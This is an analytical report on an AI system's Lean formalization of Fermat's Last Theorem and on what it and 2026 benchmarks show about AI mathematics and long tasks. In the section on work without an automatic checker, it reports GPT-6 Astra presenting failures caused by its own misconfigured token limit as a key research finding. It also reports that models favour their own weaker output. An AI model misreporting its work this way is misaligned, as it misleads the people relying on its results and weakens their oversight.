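These three results are weaker evidence against the traders than three independent surprises would be, because all three depended on the same rapid improvement in AI formalization. A trader who did not foresee that improvement would have set all three prices too low.

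## What does the finished proof show about mathematical ability?

Number theorists learned a good deal about AI from Claude's proof, but almost nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard made both points when Anthropic announced the proof. On Xena, he wrote that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", since hardly anyone had doubted the theorem and the formalization added no ideas to the published argument. In a comment to Anthropic, he said that AI-written formalizations were now "robust enough to be built upon" and noted that this one had many layers.

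The proof's layers matter because the agents proved thousands of results that other agents then used to prove harder ones. Earlier autoformalizations relied much less on AI-written definitions.

Claude's proof is strong evidence that AI can follow a known argument and fill in the steps it leaves out, and good evidence that AI can build definitions for a particular purpose. It is very weak evidence about whether AI can discover new mathematics, and other results from 2026 are a much better guide to that. The code is poor as a library for other people to use.

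### Following the argument and filling in its steps

The exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor gave the agents the outline and most of the ideas. They still had to work out the exact statement of each cited result, whether it applied, and how to prove it in Lean. Papers for specialists leave much of this out.

In one of Anthropic's excerpts, from August 11, an agent needed to show that a certain obstruction vanishes, which the Taylor–Wiles part of the argument requires. It recalled that the usual reason for this fails at p = 5, but not how the papers get around the problem. It worked out that the obstruction could survive only if a particular group of symmetries had a cyclic quotient with four elements. In the troublesome cases, that group consists of either all the permutations of five objects or only the even ones. Its largest commutative quotient then has two elements or one, so it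 has no cyclic quotient with four elements and the obstruction vanishes.

The agents often worked from memory, which was not always reliable. On August 14, one agent needed the class number of a certain quaternion algebra and recalled that it was 1. A standard formula writes 5/12 as a sum of fractions, each equal to 1 divided by a whole number, and the class number is the number of fractions in the sum. Since 5/12 is not itself a fraction of that kind, the agent reconsidered and settled on 2, which is correct because 5/12 = 1/4 + 1/6. Anthropic did not check the mathematics in these excerpts, but Lean would have rejected any proof that depended on a mistake.

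AI models rely heavily on that kind of feedback. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources. For each task, a model received a human-checked Lean statement and the written proof, and could spend up to $200 producing a proof in Lean. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could search Mathlib, test its code and revise it, and 6 when it had to give one answer without tools. In another experiment with 72 tasks, Sol's score fell from 43 or 44 to 4 when it could not run Lean but kept its files and library search.

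Claude's agents, which proved FLT, worked as Sol did, by trial and correction. In July, a few weeks before the run, Buzzard thought that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof. One reason he gave, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, was that language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible-sounding filler. Such filler doesn't compile in Lean, so Claude's proof shows that a model can complete every step of a very long argument when a program rejects each failed attempt. It gives much less reason to trust a long proof that the same model writes in English.

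### Building definitions

Buzzard's main doubt had been about definitions, because Lean cannot check whether a definition is the right one. The agents nevertheless constructed many difficult objects. Claude's list includes modular curves, deformation rings, Néron models (which extend elliptic curves and their relatives to arithmetic modulo every prime), and Tate curves (which give explicit formulas for some elliptic curves that degenerate).

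The proof's structure gave some protection against bad definitions. One part shows that the Frey curve is modular, and another uses its modularity to reach a contradiction. A definition of "modular" that was too strict would have made the first part impossible to prove, and one that was too loose would have been too weak to support Ribet's argument in the second. A definition that works in both parts is good enough for FLT, even if it differs from the textbook definition.

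It may not be good enough for anything else. Asher found that Claude's definition of modularity matches coefficients and leaves out the geometry. Claude added in its self-assessment that modularity and semistability in its code are properties of a chosen equation. Mathematicians think of them as properties of the curve, which many equations can describe. The project's documentation warns that none of its versions of the famous theorems "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

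The tests by Arnal and colleagues suggest that building theory is now the main difficulty for other models too. The best of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 281 of the 341 tasks. It introduced new definitions in 73% of its solutions, and 94% of the proof code was supporting material outside the proofs of the target theorems. A task's field of mathematics made little difference to the results. The hard tasks were those where a model had to build a lot of missing theory, and none of the nine models solved 59 of them.

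People wrote all the definitions in the benchmark's theorem statements, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can choose the definitions by which others will judge its work. The FLT run did not test this either, because the statement of FLT involves only whole numbers.

### Did Claude meet Buzzard's April challenges?

In April, Buzzard had challenged believers in autoformalization to prove Mazur's theorem and to define moduli spaces of PEL abelian varieties, and Claude did part of each task.

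Lean's *Mazur's torsion theorem*, an entry in a list of formalization problems, gives the full statement. The rational points of finite order on an elliptic curve over the rationals form one of fifteen groups. Eleven are cyclic, with 1 to 10 or 12 elements. The other four are products of a group of 2 elements and a cyclic group of 2, 4, 6 or 8 elements. So no such curve has a rational point of order 11 or of any finite order above 12.

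Claude proved much less than this. Its main result covers only points of prime order on Frey curves. For elliptic curves in general, Anthropic's timeline mentions only one excluded order, 19, for which the agents used a separate argument. A curve with a rational point of order 19 would give a rational solution to a certain equation, and an explicit formula turns any such solution into a rational point on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. That curve has only three rational points, (5, 9), (5, −10) and the point at infinity, which leaves three possibilities to rule out.

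So Claude overcame the obstacle that led Buzzard to name this theorem, the need for modular curves defined over the integers, though it did not prove the theorem itself. The agents built enough of this theory to study X₀(p) modulo p itself. Their result on the Eisenstein quotient is also one of the deepest parts of Mazur's argument. Extending the result to all fifteen groups would take more work that FLT doesn't require.

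Buzzard's other challenge asked for a general definition of moduli spaces of abelian varieties. The modular curves in Claude's proof are among the simplest examples, since they parametrize elliptic curves, which are abelian varieties of dimension one.

The agents also seem to have worked with abelian varieties of dimension two. Ribet's proof compares modular curves with Shimura curves, whose points represent abelian surfaces with extra symmetries called quaternionic multiplication. On August 15 an agent was planning a construction with Drinfeld's p-adic upper half-plane, a standard tool for studying Shimura curves. Two days later, an agent was rechecking a lemma about abelian varieties with quaternionic multiplication and a level structure, which are the E and the L of PEL in Buzzard's challenge.

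Neither Anthropic's timeline nor Claude's list of what it built mentions a general definition of these moduli spaces. The agents replaced the general theory with the special cases they needed. Buzzard was right that a proof of FLT needs some kind of moduli space, but the task he set was harder than what the proof required.

Lean's list of formalization problems includes another of his challenges, to construct the Jacobian of any compact Riemann surface. The FLT code contains a special case of this too, the Jacobians of modular curves.

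### Discovery came first

In 2026, AI models solved several well-known open problems before any of them had formalized FLT. It had seemed natural to expect the opposite order, because formalization starts from a known proof. Urban's 2021 forecasts had FLT formally verified 20 years before a machine would find a proof by itself.

The Erdős counterexample came in May. Buzzard recalls on Xena Project that he first asked whether anyone had formalized it, and nobody had. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, on July 10 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took an hour to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture states that if a network stays connected when any single link fails, it has a collection of closed loops that together run along every link exactly twice.

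On July 19, less than three weeks before the FLT run began, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that an AI had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps defined by polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then different inputs always give different outputs, and another polynomial map reverses the first. Roytburg reports that the counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place.

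A counterexample can be short even when finding it takes great ingenuity. Anyone with the right software can compute the determinant and the three outputs, and Buzzard said the result had been checked in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Formalizing FLT required thousands of pages of supporting theory but no new idea. On the Erdős problem, OpenAI's model could cite a theorem, but a complete formalization had to include that theorem's long proof.

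Translating a proof may still be easier than discovering it. The forecasters went wrong by comparing one very long translation with discoveries that could be short.

The Riemann hypothesis required both discovery and formalization on a huge scale. On November 16, 13 weeks after Claude finished FLT, Alpöge and Claude proved a stronger statement, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's expertise played a major role in repeated attempts to get closer to the result. Claude's attempts at a readable text came to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. This let mathematicians check the proof before anyone fully understood it. Anthropic had already noticed that writing Lean seemed to help Claude prove new results, because it could test its ideas on partial proofs.

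In August, TNW reported the mathematician Timothy Gowers's argument that the widely quoted AI breakthroughs were counterexamples, not proofs. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem does not rebut this argument, because Wiles and Taylor had found the proof three decades earlier. The cycle double cover conjecture was already an exception to the pattern Gowers described, and the Riemann hypothesis is a decisive one.

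During the FLT run, the agents sometimes showed real inventiveness, but on the scale of a lemma. On August 15 one of them had to show that the size n of a group of symmetries divides the degree m of a function that the symmetries leave unchanged. It noticed that m is the number of points on a circle where the function takes a suitable value. If no symmetry fixes any of these points, the symmetries move the points around in separate sets of n, so n must divide m. The agent called this route "beautiful" but dropped it because it relied on a way of counting that nobody had yet proved on the platform.

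### Code for other people to use

Claude's proof is about six times as long as Mathlib but takes nearly 20 times as long to compile, so its average line takes more than three times as long. Most figures in the table comparing the two come from Claude's self-assessment, but Mathlib's compile time is an estimate based on Buzzard's ratio.

| | Claude's proof | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 13.4 million | 2.25 million |
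| Time to compile on 96 cores | 5 hours 52 minutes | about 18 minutes |
| Files longer than 1,500 lines | more than 900 | 2 |
| Changes to Lean's computation limits | in about 11,700 files | 5 lines |

Lean limits how much computation it spends on any one step. Some of Claude's files raise these limits to 2,000 times the default, and others remove them. Such code is hard to maintain. A move from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed about a quarter of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. An AI agent could probably do that work, but somebody would have to pay for it again as Lean and Mathlib changed.

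The code is also hard to read, since it has no comments and many of the names are machine-generated. Anthropic provided a written walk-through and web pages for browsing the proof, which Buzzard found easier to explore than the files. These help readers find things, but the code still isn't an explanation of why the theorem is true.

Even good code would face a long wait to enter Mathlib. TNW reports that the library had around 3,000 open submissions in September, more than 600 of them active in the review queue, and that it does not accept reviews by AI. Human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. Claude suggested that people use its files as a reference and write new versions of the most useful parts for Mathlib. That would preserve some of the work's value, though a person would still have to understand each piece.

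### Can a poor formalization be worse than none?

In October 2026, Buzzard, Jeremy Avigad and five co-authors argued that a "lousy formalization" of existing results is worse than none, and that a formal proof isn't worth much if nobody uses it. Confirming a theorem that nobody seriously doubted adds very little. The value has to come from what mathematicians can do with the code afterward, such as generalizing a result, connecting it to another field or finding a better version of a concept.

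Avigad and colleagues gave sphere packing as an example. After Math Inc's system completed the proof in dimension 8, the original human team tried to clean up the AI-written code. They found that this took more effort than it was worth, so they discarded the code and did the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues thought that Claude's FLT code, too, "probably has little ongoing value".

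Buzzard publicly endorsed that judgment six weeks after Anthropic quoted him calling AI formalizations robust enough to build on. The two views are compatible. The run showed that AI agents can build many layers on their own work, but mathematicians may still not want to build on these particular files, which contain restricted theorems and much duplication.

Lack of use alone does not make code worse than no code. Avigad and colleagues thought a rushed effort could be worse than none because of its indirect effects. They feared it could discourage good research and disrupt the norms that research depends on, and that the field might take decades to recover. There is little evidence of such damage so far, and both the sphere packing team and Buzzard carried on. However, people without a five-year grant might find it harder to get support for a careful version of something a company has already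 announced.

The main argument on the other side is that a correct formal proof is valuable, above all to referees, even if its code is ugly and nobody reuses it. Finding the gap in Wiles's first proof took two months of intensive review. Buzzard makes this argument on Xena, writing that some papers in his field assume results "known to the experts" and that formalization will show exactly what each proof assumes. He also expects it to reveal whether any arguments are incomplete in the Langlands program, the large body of work that links number theory to harmonic analysis.

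Avigad and colleagues accept part of this argument. They find OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations mostly incomprehensible, and they say the Lean version played a key role in establishing that the solution is correct.

The value of a poor formalization therefore depends largely on how much doubt it removes. For FLT, Buzzard put that doubt at 0.1%. For a new theorem whose only written proof runs to 250,000 unreadable pages, Lean code may be the only practical check. A referee would still have to check that the Lean statement matches the claim and judge whether the result is interesting, but would no longer have to search every page for gaps.

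### What remains of the Imperial project

Claude has overtaken the Imperial project only in proving FLT in Lean. Nobody has yet formalized the modern route, which Buzzard's team is following toward a more general modularity lifting theorem than the one Claude proved. The team is still adding to Mathlib, and the explorable document is yet to come.

Claude's code could help prove one of the project's assumptions. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* reduces FLT to two hard statements about the Frey curve, one due to Mazur and the other to Wiles, and leaves Mazur's until after the first phase. Claude has proved as much of Mazur's statement as FLT needs, starting from the same reduction, so its proof should combine with the project's work without much difficulty.

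Buzzard could in principle import that result and stop assuming it. He would still assume other theorems from the 1980s, such as cyclic base change, which carries automorphic forms from one number field to a larger one. The project is also meant to let people explore the proof, and the import would add a large amount of code that they cannot easily read.

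## What does the run show about AI's ability to carry out long tasks?

A long-horizon task takes days or longer and has many steps that depend on one another. Claude's agents completed one when they formalized FLT, but they worked as a team, with a shared record of the work and a program that checked every proof. The run is much weaker evidence that a single agent can carry out a long task on its own.

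### What "long" can mean

**Elapsed time**, how long the work takes by the clock, was 11 days for this run. It depends heavily on the number of agents. On the same platform, six agents spent 13 days on the bandit textbook and wrote about a ninetieth as much code.

**Total work** is the amount of effort, measured in tokens, pages or human working hours. It grows with every added job, even an unrelated one. For example, the newsletter Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens trying out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its writers could think of. That is over three times the six billion tokens that Claude's agents wrote (though the newsletter's figure may include text the model read), but it was spread over many separate tasks.

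**The longest dependent chain** is the longest series of steps that one agent has to keep coherent, with each step building on earlier ones. Doubts about AI's ability to carry out long tasks mostly concern this chain, because forgetting one decision can spoil all the work that follows. Measuring the chain in the FLT run would require the agents' full logs, which Anthropic has not published.

### METR's time horizon

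The best-known measure of AI on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time, and takes the horizon as the point where the curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

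Time horizons rose quickly in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had so few long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

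METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20 and includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

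METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, so the 11 days of the FLT run can't be placed on its scale. Nobody knows how long people would have taken to do the same work. In 2023 Joseph Myers used 100 and 500 person-years as illustrations. At 2,000 working hours a year, even 100 person-years is 200,000 hours, or 12,500 times the longest horizon that METR considers reliable. A horizon also summarizes success rates over many tasks and repeated runs. Anthropic has reported only one run with the setup that worked, and a single success would be unsurprising even from a system that fails half the time.

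METR's trend would need 14 doublings to get from 12 hours in February 2026 to 200,000 hours. If horizons kept doubling about every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, that would happen in 2034. With the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports, it would happen in late 2030.

Such a long extrapolation is very unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even so, a gap of four to eight years needs an explanation. The most likely one is that formalizing FLT was not a single 200,000-hour task in METR's sense.

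METR counts work as one task only if people can't trivially split it into independent pieces, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's example of a single long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

### One long task or 29,500 short ones?

Dividing the totals for the run by the number of theorems and lemmas gives an idea of the size of each piece of work.

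| | Total | Per theorem | Per lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6 billion | 200,000 | 11,000 |
| Lines of Lean | 13.4 million | 450 | 25 |
| Lines without boilerplate | 10.5 million | 360 | 20 |

Anthropic has said only that there were "dozens" of agents. If there were 50, each theorem took a little under half an hour of one agent's time on average, and with 100 it would be under an hour. The agents spent most of that time on work other than writing the final code. At roughly 20 tokens per line, 13.4 million lines come to about 270 million tokens, less than 5% of the total. The rest must have been mostly reasoning, planning, reviews and discarded attempts.

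Some theorems needed much longer proofs than average. One agent finished the Langlands–Tunnell step in just over two hours with a proof of 7,300 lines, 16 times the average length, and the platform accepted it on the first try. The agent drew on an earlier proof that was two days old, so at least some useful work carried over from one day to the next.

Most of the proving nevertheless resembles METR's 1,000 math problems. Chen and colleagues designed Prove2Me to let members of the public pool their agents' efforts, and say that contributors need no expertise in Lean or the underlying mathematics. This can only work if an agent can prove one statement while knowing very little about the rest of the project.

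The agents also had to choose which statements to prove. They started with one line of Lean and a body of papers, and had to write thousands of intermediate statements that were true, within their ability to prove, and together sufficient to prove the theorem. FLT was therefore one long task for the agents planning the proof, and they made it manageable by dividing it into many short ones. Nearly all the labor went into the short tasks, but dividing up the proof is better evidence of the ability to carry out long tasks.

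### Keeping the plan together

In several cases in Anthropic's timeline, agents changed the plan after seeing how one part affected another. Late on August 10, an agent was checking a lemma that a colleague had estimated would take a few days. It noticed that the proof relied on Ribet's theorem, which the project estimated would take months. It found a shortcut that worked for the Frey curve but not for the lemma as stated, which covered semistable curves in general.

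On August 13, the agents reorganized the dependency graph, and the number of proved theorems in it fell for a while because the new route no longer used some finished results. Three days later, an agent abandoned a statement about modular curves near their cusps because the platform had nothing to support it, and replaced it with an algebraic version that could be based on existing results.

Lean could not have made any of these decisions, because it checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is useful or whether a different one would be easier to prove. Humans also gave little direction, and the instructions that Anthropic quotes only set priorities.

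The agents also had to build on results they had not yet proved. By August 15 they had all sixteen steps they needed for the Eichler–Shimura congruence, which helps connect modular forms to Galois representations, but those steps still depended on one foundational result that nobody had proved. If its statement had been wrong, the agents might have had to redo much of the work built on it. Two days later, all the parts fitted together.

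The agents were bad at judging how long things would take, as their estimates for Mazur's theorem had shown. This did little harm because dozens of agents could work on many parts at once. In a project with a fixed budget or deadline, such estimates could lead a planner to drop the wrong parts.

### How much the checking helped

The main reason for caution is that Lean checked every proof as soon as an agent submitted it. If the agents had worked without any checking and got each of 29,500 theorems right 99.99% of the time, the chance of a proof with no errors would have been 0.9999²⁹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 99.9% per theorem, it would have been practically zero.

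Now suppose that the agents are much worse and prove a given theorem only half the time, but Lean rejects every failure and they can try each theorem up to 20 times. The chance of failing all 20 attempts is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, so the chance of proving all 29,500 theorems is about 97%. The agents need only two attempts per theorem on average. With a checker to keep mistakes from accumulating, an unreliable agent mostly costs more money.

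Real attempts are not independent in this way. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. Retrying alone would not have been enough for Claude's agents, which had to split a statement or find another route when they kept failing to prove it.

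Checking was still essential: without Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol lost about nine tenths of its score in one of the experiments by Arnal and colleagues.

Claude's agents also knew from the start that their overall strategy led to a proof, because Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had written it out, though the agents sometimes had to abandon a route to a lemma. In research, the overall strategy may be wrong, and it can take a long time to find out.

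The graph of theorems stored much of what the agents would otherwise have had to remember, and Anthropic credits it with "mitigating memory degradation". DAPLab concludes that agents' environments "matter as much as the models themselves", and the failure of the earlier attempts is consistent with this.

The Imperial project also relies on a written record, its blueprint, and no human team could formalize FLT from memory, so the use of such a record is not in itself a weakness. It matters more that people who had watched Claude's agents fail gave them their system, while Buzzard and his colleagues set up their own.

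### Long work without an automatic checker

AI models do noticeably worse when a person has to judge the result. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on work that its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against a rubric of what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

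In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading rubric. They count this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier rubric items. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks.

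Anthropic considers Fable 5.1 roughly comparable to the model that formalized FLT. In Epoch's test, Fable 5.1 received many examples of the group's house style but produced a chart too cluttered to communicate its point.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models met the contractor standard at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

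An agent with that last habit cannot reliably tell when its work needs another try. Claude's agents learned this from Lean's checks thousands of times a day. Without such a check, an error can survive, as in an example from October that Hong and colleagues describe. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

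Epoch's tasks do not isolate the effect of length. A model can fail at a short task, such as designing a chart, because it lacks taste. But if models misjudge their own work even on short tasks, longer tasks without a checker should be riskier.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI's work on each project with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index first came out.

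METR's November update also included work that depends on judgment. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, as METR's own researchers do. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The most pessimistic figures come from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares benchmark horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. Naam extrapolates METR's measure to September 2026 and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the implied horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI, and 177 times the 9 minutes or so for Google. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on Epoch's index, not from a METR measurement. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfill, an objection Naam discusses. Even if the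 true gap is ten times smaller, a horizon from clean, automatically scored tasks would be a poor guide to everyday research work.

Formalizing mathematics in Lean is about as different from that everyday work as a task can be. The FLT run had an exact goal, and a program could check whether each step was correct. Its approach should carry over best to other large jobs with these features, such as rewriting software that already has thorough tests.

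### Separating the model from the harness

Anthropic's account does not establish how much of the result was due to the model. A fair test would be to run the same model on the same theorem with the same budget, several times with Prove2Me and several times without it. Running weaker models on Prove2Me would show how far good organization can make up for a less capable model.

Anthropic's researchers also tried the platform on a smaller scale. Agents on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, so the approach does not require dozens of agents. But there was no matching attempt off the platform, so this doesn't show what the agents could have done without it.

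Some more specific experiments would help:

- **Erase the agents' memories.** Replace every agent with a fresh copy after each theorem and leave the graph in place. If the run goes just as well, the continuity was in the graph. If it slows down badly, the agents were carrying something important that they had not written down.
- **Delay the checking.** Let agents run Lean only once a day. This would show how well they can keep a growing body of work correct between checks.
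- **Withhold the plan.** Give the agents the cited theorems but not the exposition that connects them, so that they have to work out the overall route. A model may remember Wiles's argument from its training, so a more recent or obscure theorem would make a better test.
- **Withhold the platform.** Give the agents Lean, ordinary files and a way to exchange messages, and see whether they build something like Prove2Me for themselves.

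Withholding the platform would be the most informative test of ability on long tasks in general. Most projects do not come with a system designed for them, and people who run large ones have to notice when they are losing track of the work and reorganize it. In the early attempts at FLT, the agents lost track and people reorganized the work. If a later model recovered from the same confusion without help, that would be much stronger evidence that the model itself could manage a long task.

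## Can AI now formalize any published proof?

Nobody has shown that AI can formalize every published proof. By late 2026, a mathematician with a few AI subscriptions could often formalize a paper in a familiar field within days, and the company Axiom had formalized a proof longer than that of FLT. But in these cases people chose which proofs to attempt and mostly reported their successes. According to a summary by Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Avigad and colleagues think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner.

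### Why FLT is a favorable example

Developers decide which theorems to attempt and which results to announce. Anthropic picked FLT, failed several times, changed its method and announced the attempt that worked. Such announcements show what AI can do at its best, but not how many other theorems the same system would have failed to formalize. Buzzard raised this objection in April about much easier targets, and it applies equally to hard ones.

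Wiles's proof of FLT is also unusually well explained. Mathematicians have spent three decades presenting it in seminars, courses and books, and Darmon, Diamond and Taylor wrote a single account of the whole argument. An ordinary research paper may have only a few dozen careful readers, and someone formalizing it may have no second account to consult when a step is unclear.

The classification of finite simple groups is the best evidence that AI can formalize proofs from a messier literature. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In 24 days, dozens of agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean, over three times as many as in Claude's proof of FLT. They had more human help than Claude's agents did, because engineers and mathematicians directed the work and the team gave them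 a blueprint to start from.

The speed surprised people working on the same problem. A team from Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick had spent seven months on four theorems that lead toward the classification, producing 994,000 lines of code with a system called FormaTheoria. On September 3, a Chinese newspaper report by Han (韩, 2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, said that team member Yuan Zhou thought a complete formalization was still a huge distance away. Less than eight weeks later, Axiom announced a complete formalization.

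Axiom's agents could not translate the published proofs directly. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, besides many typographical errors and missing assumptions. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an issue in a published argument for this theorem, which they avoided by taking another route. Nobody can formalize a faulty proof exactly as written, so AI will never be able to formalize every published proof. A more useful question is how often AI can formalize a correct proof, or repair one that is nearly correct.

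### Mathematicians who formalize their own papers

Scott Armstrong works on analysis at the French research agency CNRS and Sorbonne University. In early April 2026 he and Julia Kempe finished formalizing De Giorgi–Nash–Moser theory, a classic body of results on how smooth the solutions of certain equations are. At that point he did not expect to be formalizing his own research articles by the end of the year. On October 4, Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, listed what he and his collaborators had formalized in the previous two or three weeks:

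| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which limits where a fluid flow can become singular, and the existence of weak solutions | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two sets of conditions under which a fluid flow stays smooth | about 48 hours | 208,000 |
| Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper on anomalous diffusion | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
| Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol's paper on the limits of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution | 1–2 days | 87,000 |
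| Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher's paper on high-contrast homogenization | not stated | 381,000 |

He had also formalized two papers he had not yet posted, one in more than a million lines. Formalization of the diffusion paper covered almost 100 pages a day, about ten times the pace of the Isabelle topology project in April.

Two of the papers in the table were very recent. The one by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol responds to a result that OpenAI had only just announced, so the models almost certainly had not seen the paper in training. This is useful evidence that AI can formalize an argument without training on years of commentary about it, though the background theory in both papers is well known.

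Armstrong describes a setup that other mathematicians could copy. One strong model directs up to 12 cheaper agents. It manages a graph of the proof, writes the most important statements in Lean and freezes them so the other agents cannot change them. The cheapest agents get about 80% of their work right, and better models fix the rest. He recommends at least one $200 subscription, ideally two from different companies, and has several himself.

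Armstrong's instructions also show how much a user can do to make the job easier. For a known theorem, he advises supplying several accounts of it and having an agent pick the most convenient proof to formalize. Someone checking a particular paper cannot choose a different proof. Armstrong is also an expert in the field, so he can notice when a frozen statement is wrong. His list contains no failures, and he does not claim that it is a complete record of his attempts.

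*Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives a similar account from Mitchell Taylor, who had much less programming experience. He took a Lean course in late 2025 and thinks he was probably the worst student in it. But once AI could write the code, about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that the Lean versions of his papers were correct. In February 2026 a colleague suggested trying to formalize their work, and within a month they had two of their joint papers in Lean. The job was far from trivial then and the code was very poor, but by November the job was much easier and the code much better.

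Mitchell Taylor uses the method as a research tool. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can invalidate the whole paper. Formalizing each part as soon as he finishes it lets him take more risks with the next. He reports that more than a dozen people in his research community have verified their own papers. That is good evidence that the method does not depend on one unusually skilled user, but the success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many tried.

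In an even smaller trial, Anthropic used three personal Claude subscriptions over three days to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem. The proof uses the circle method, which expresses the number of ways to write a number as a sum of three primes as an integral around a circle. Vinogradov proved the theorem in 1937 and many textbooks now cover it, so this was another well-documented target. Anthropic concludes that ordinary subscribers could formalize major results together if they had the right software. One success makes this plausible, but doesn't show how many major results they could formalize.

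### What AutoformBench measured

AutoformBench, a benchmark Arnal and colleagues published in November 2026, reports failures as well as successes. Its 341 tasks come from 24 sources, mostly MIT lecture notes, on subjects from algebraic geometry to probability. The team looked for theorems with difficult proofs and spread them across the chapters of each source. They avoided theorems that Mathlib already covered, but stayed close enough to its material for an agent to make progress.

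Specialists from the annotation company Labelbox, all with at least a PhD, wrote each theorem in Lean along with the definitions needed to state it. Another expert reviewed the result, and then Arnal and colleagues reviewed it with help from AI models.

Translating a source literally into Lean would sometimes have produced a false statement. One source, on functions that assign a number to every subset of a set V, gives the smallest value of such a function F as F(V) minus the smallest size of a certain vector. Suppose that V has one element and F(V) = −1. The smallest value is −1, but the printed formula gives −1 − 1 = −2. The formula is missing two factors of 1/2. With them, it gives the correct value, −1/2 − 1/2 = −1. The Lean version uses the corrected formula, since no model could have proved the printed one.

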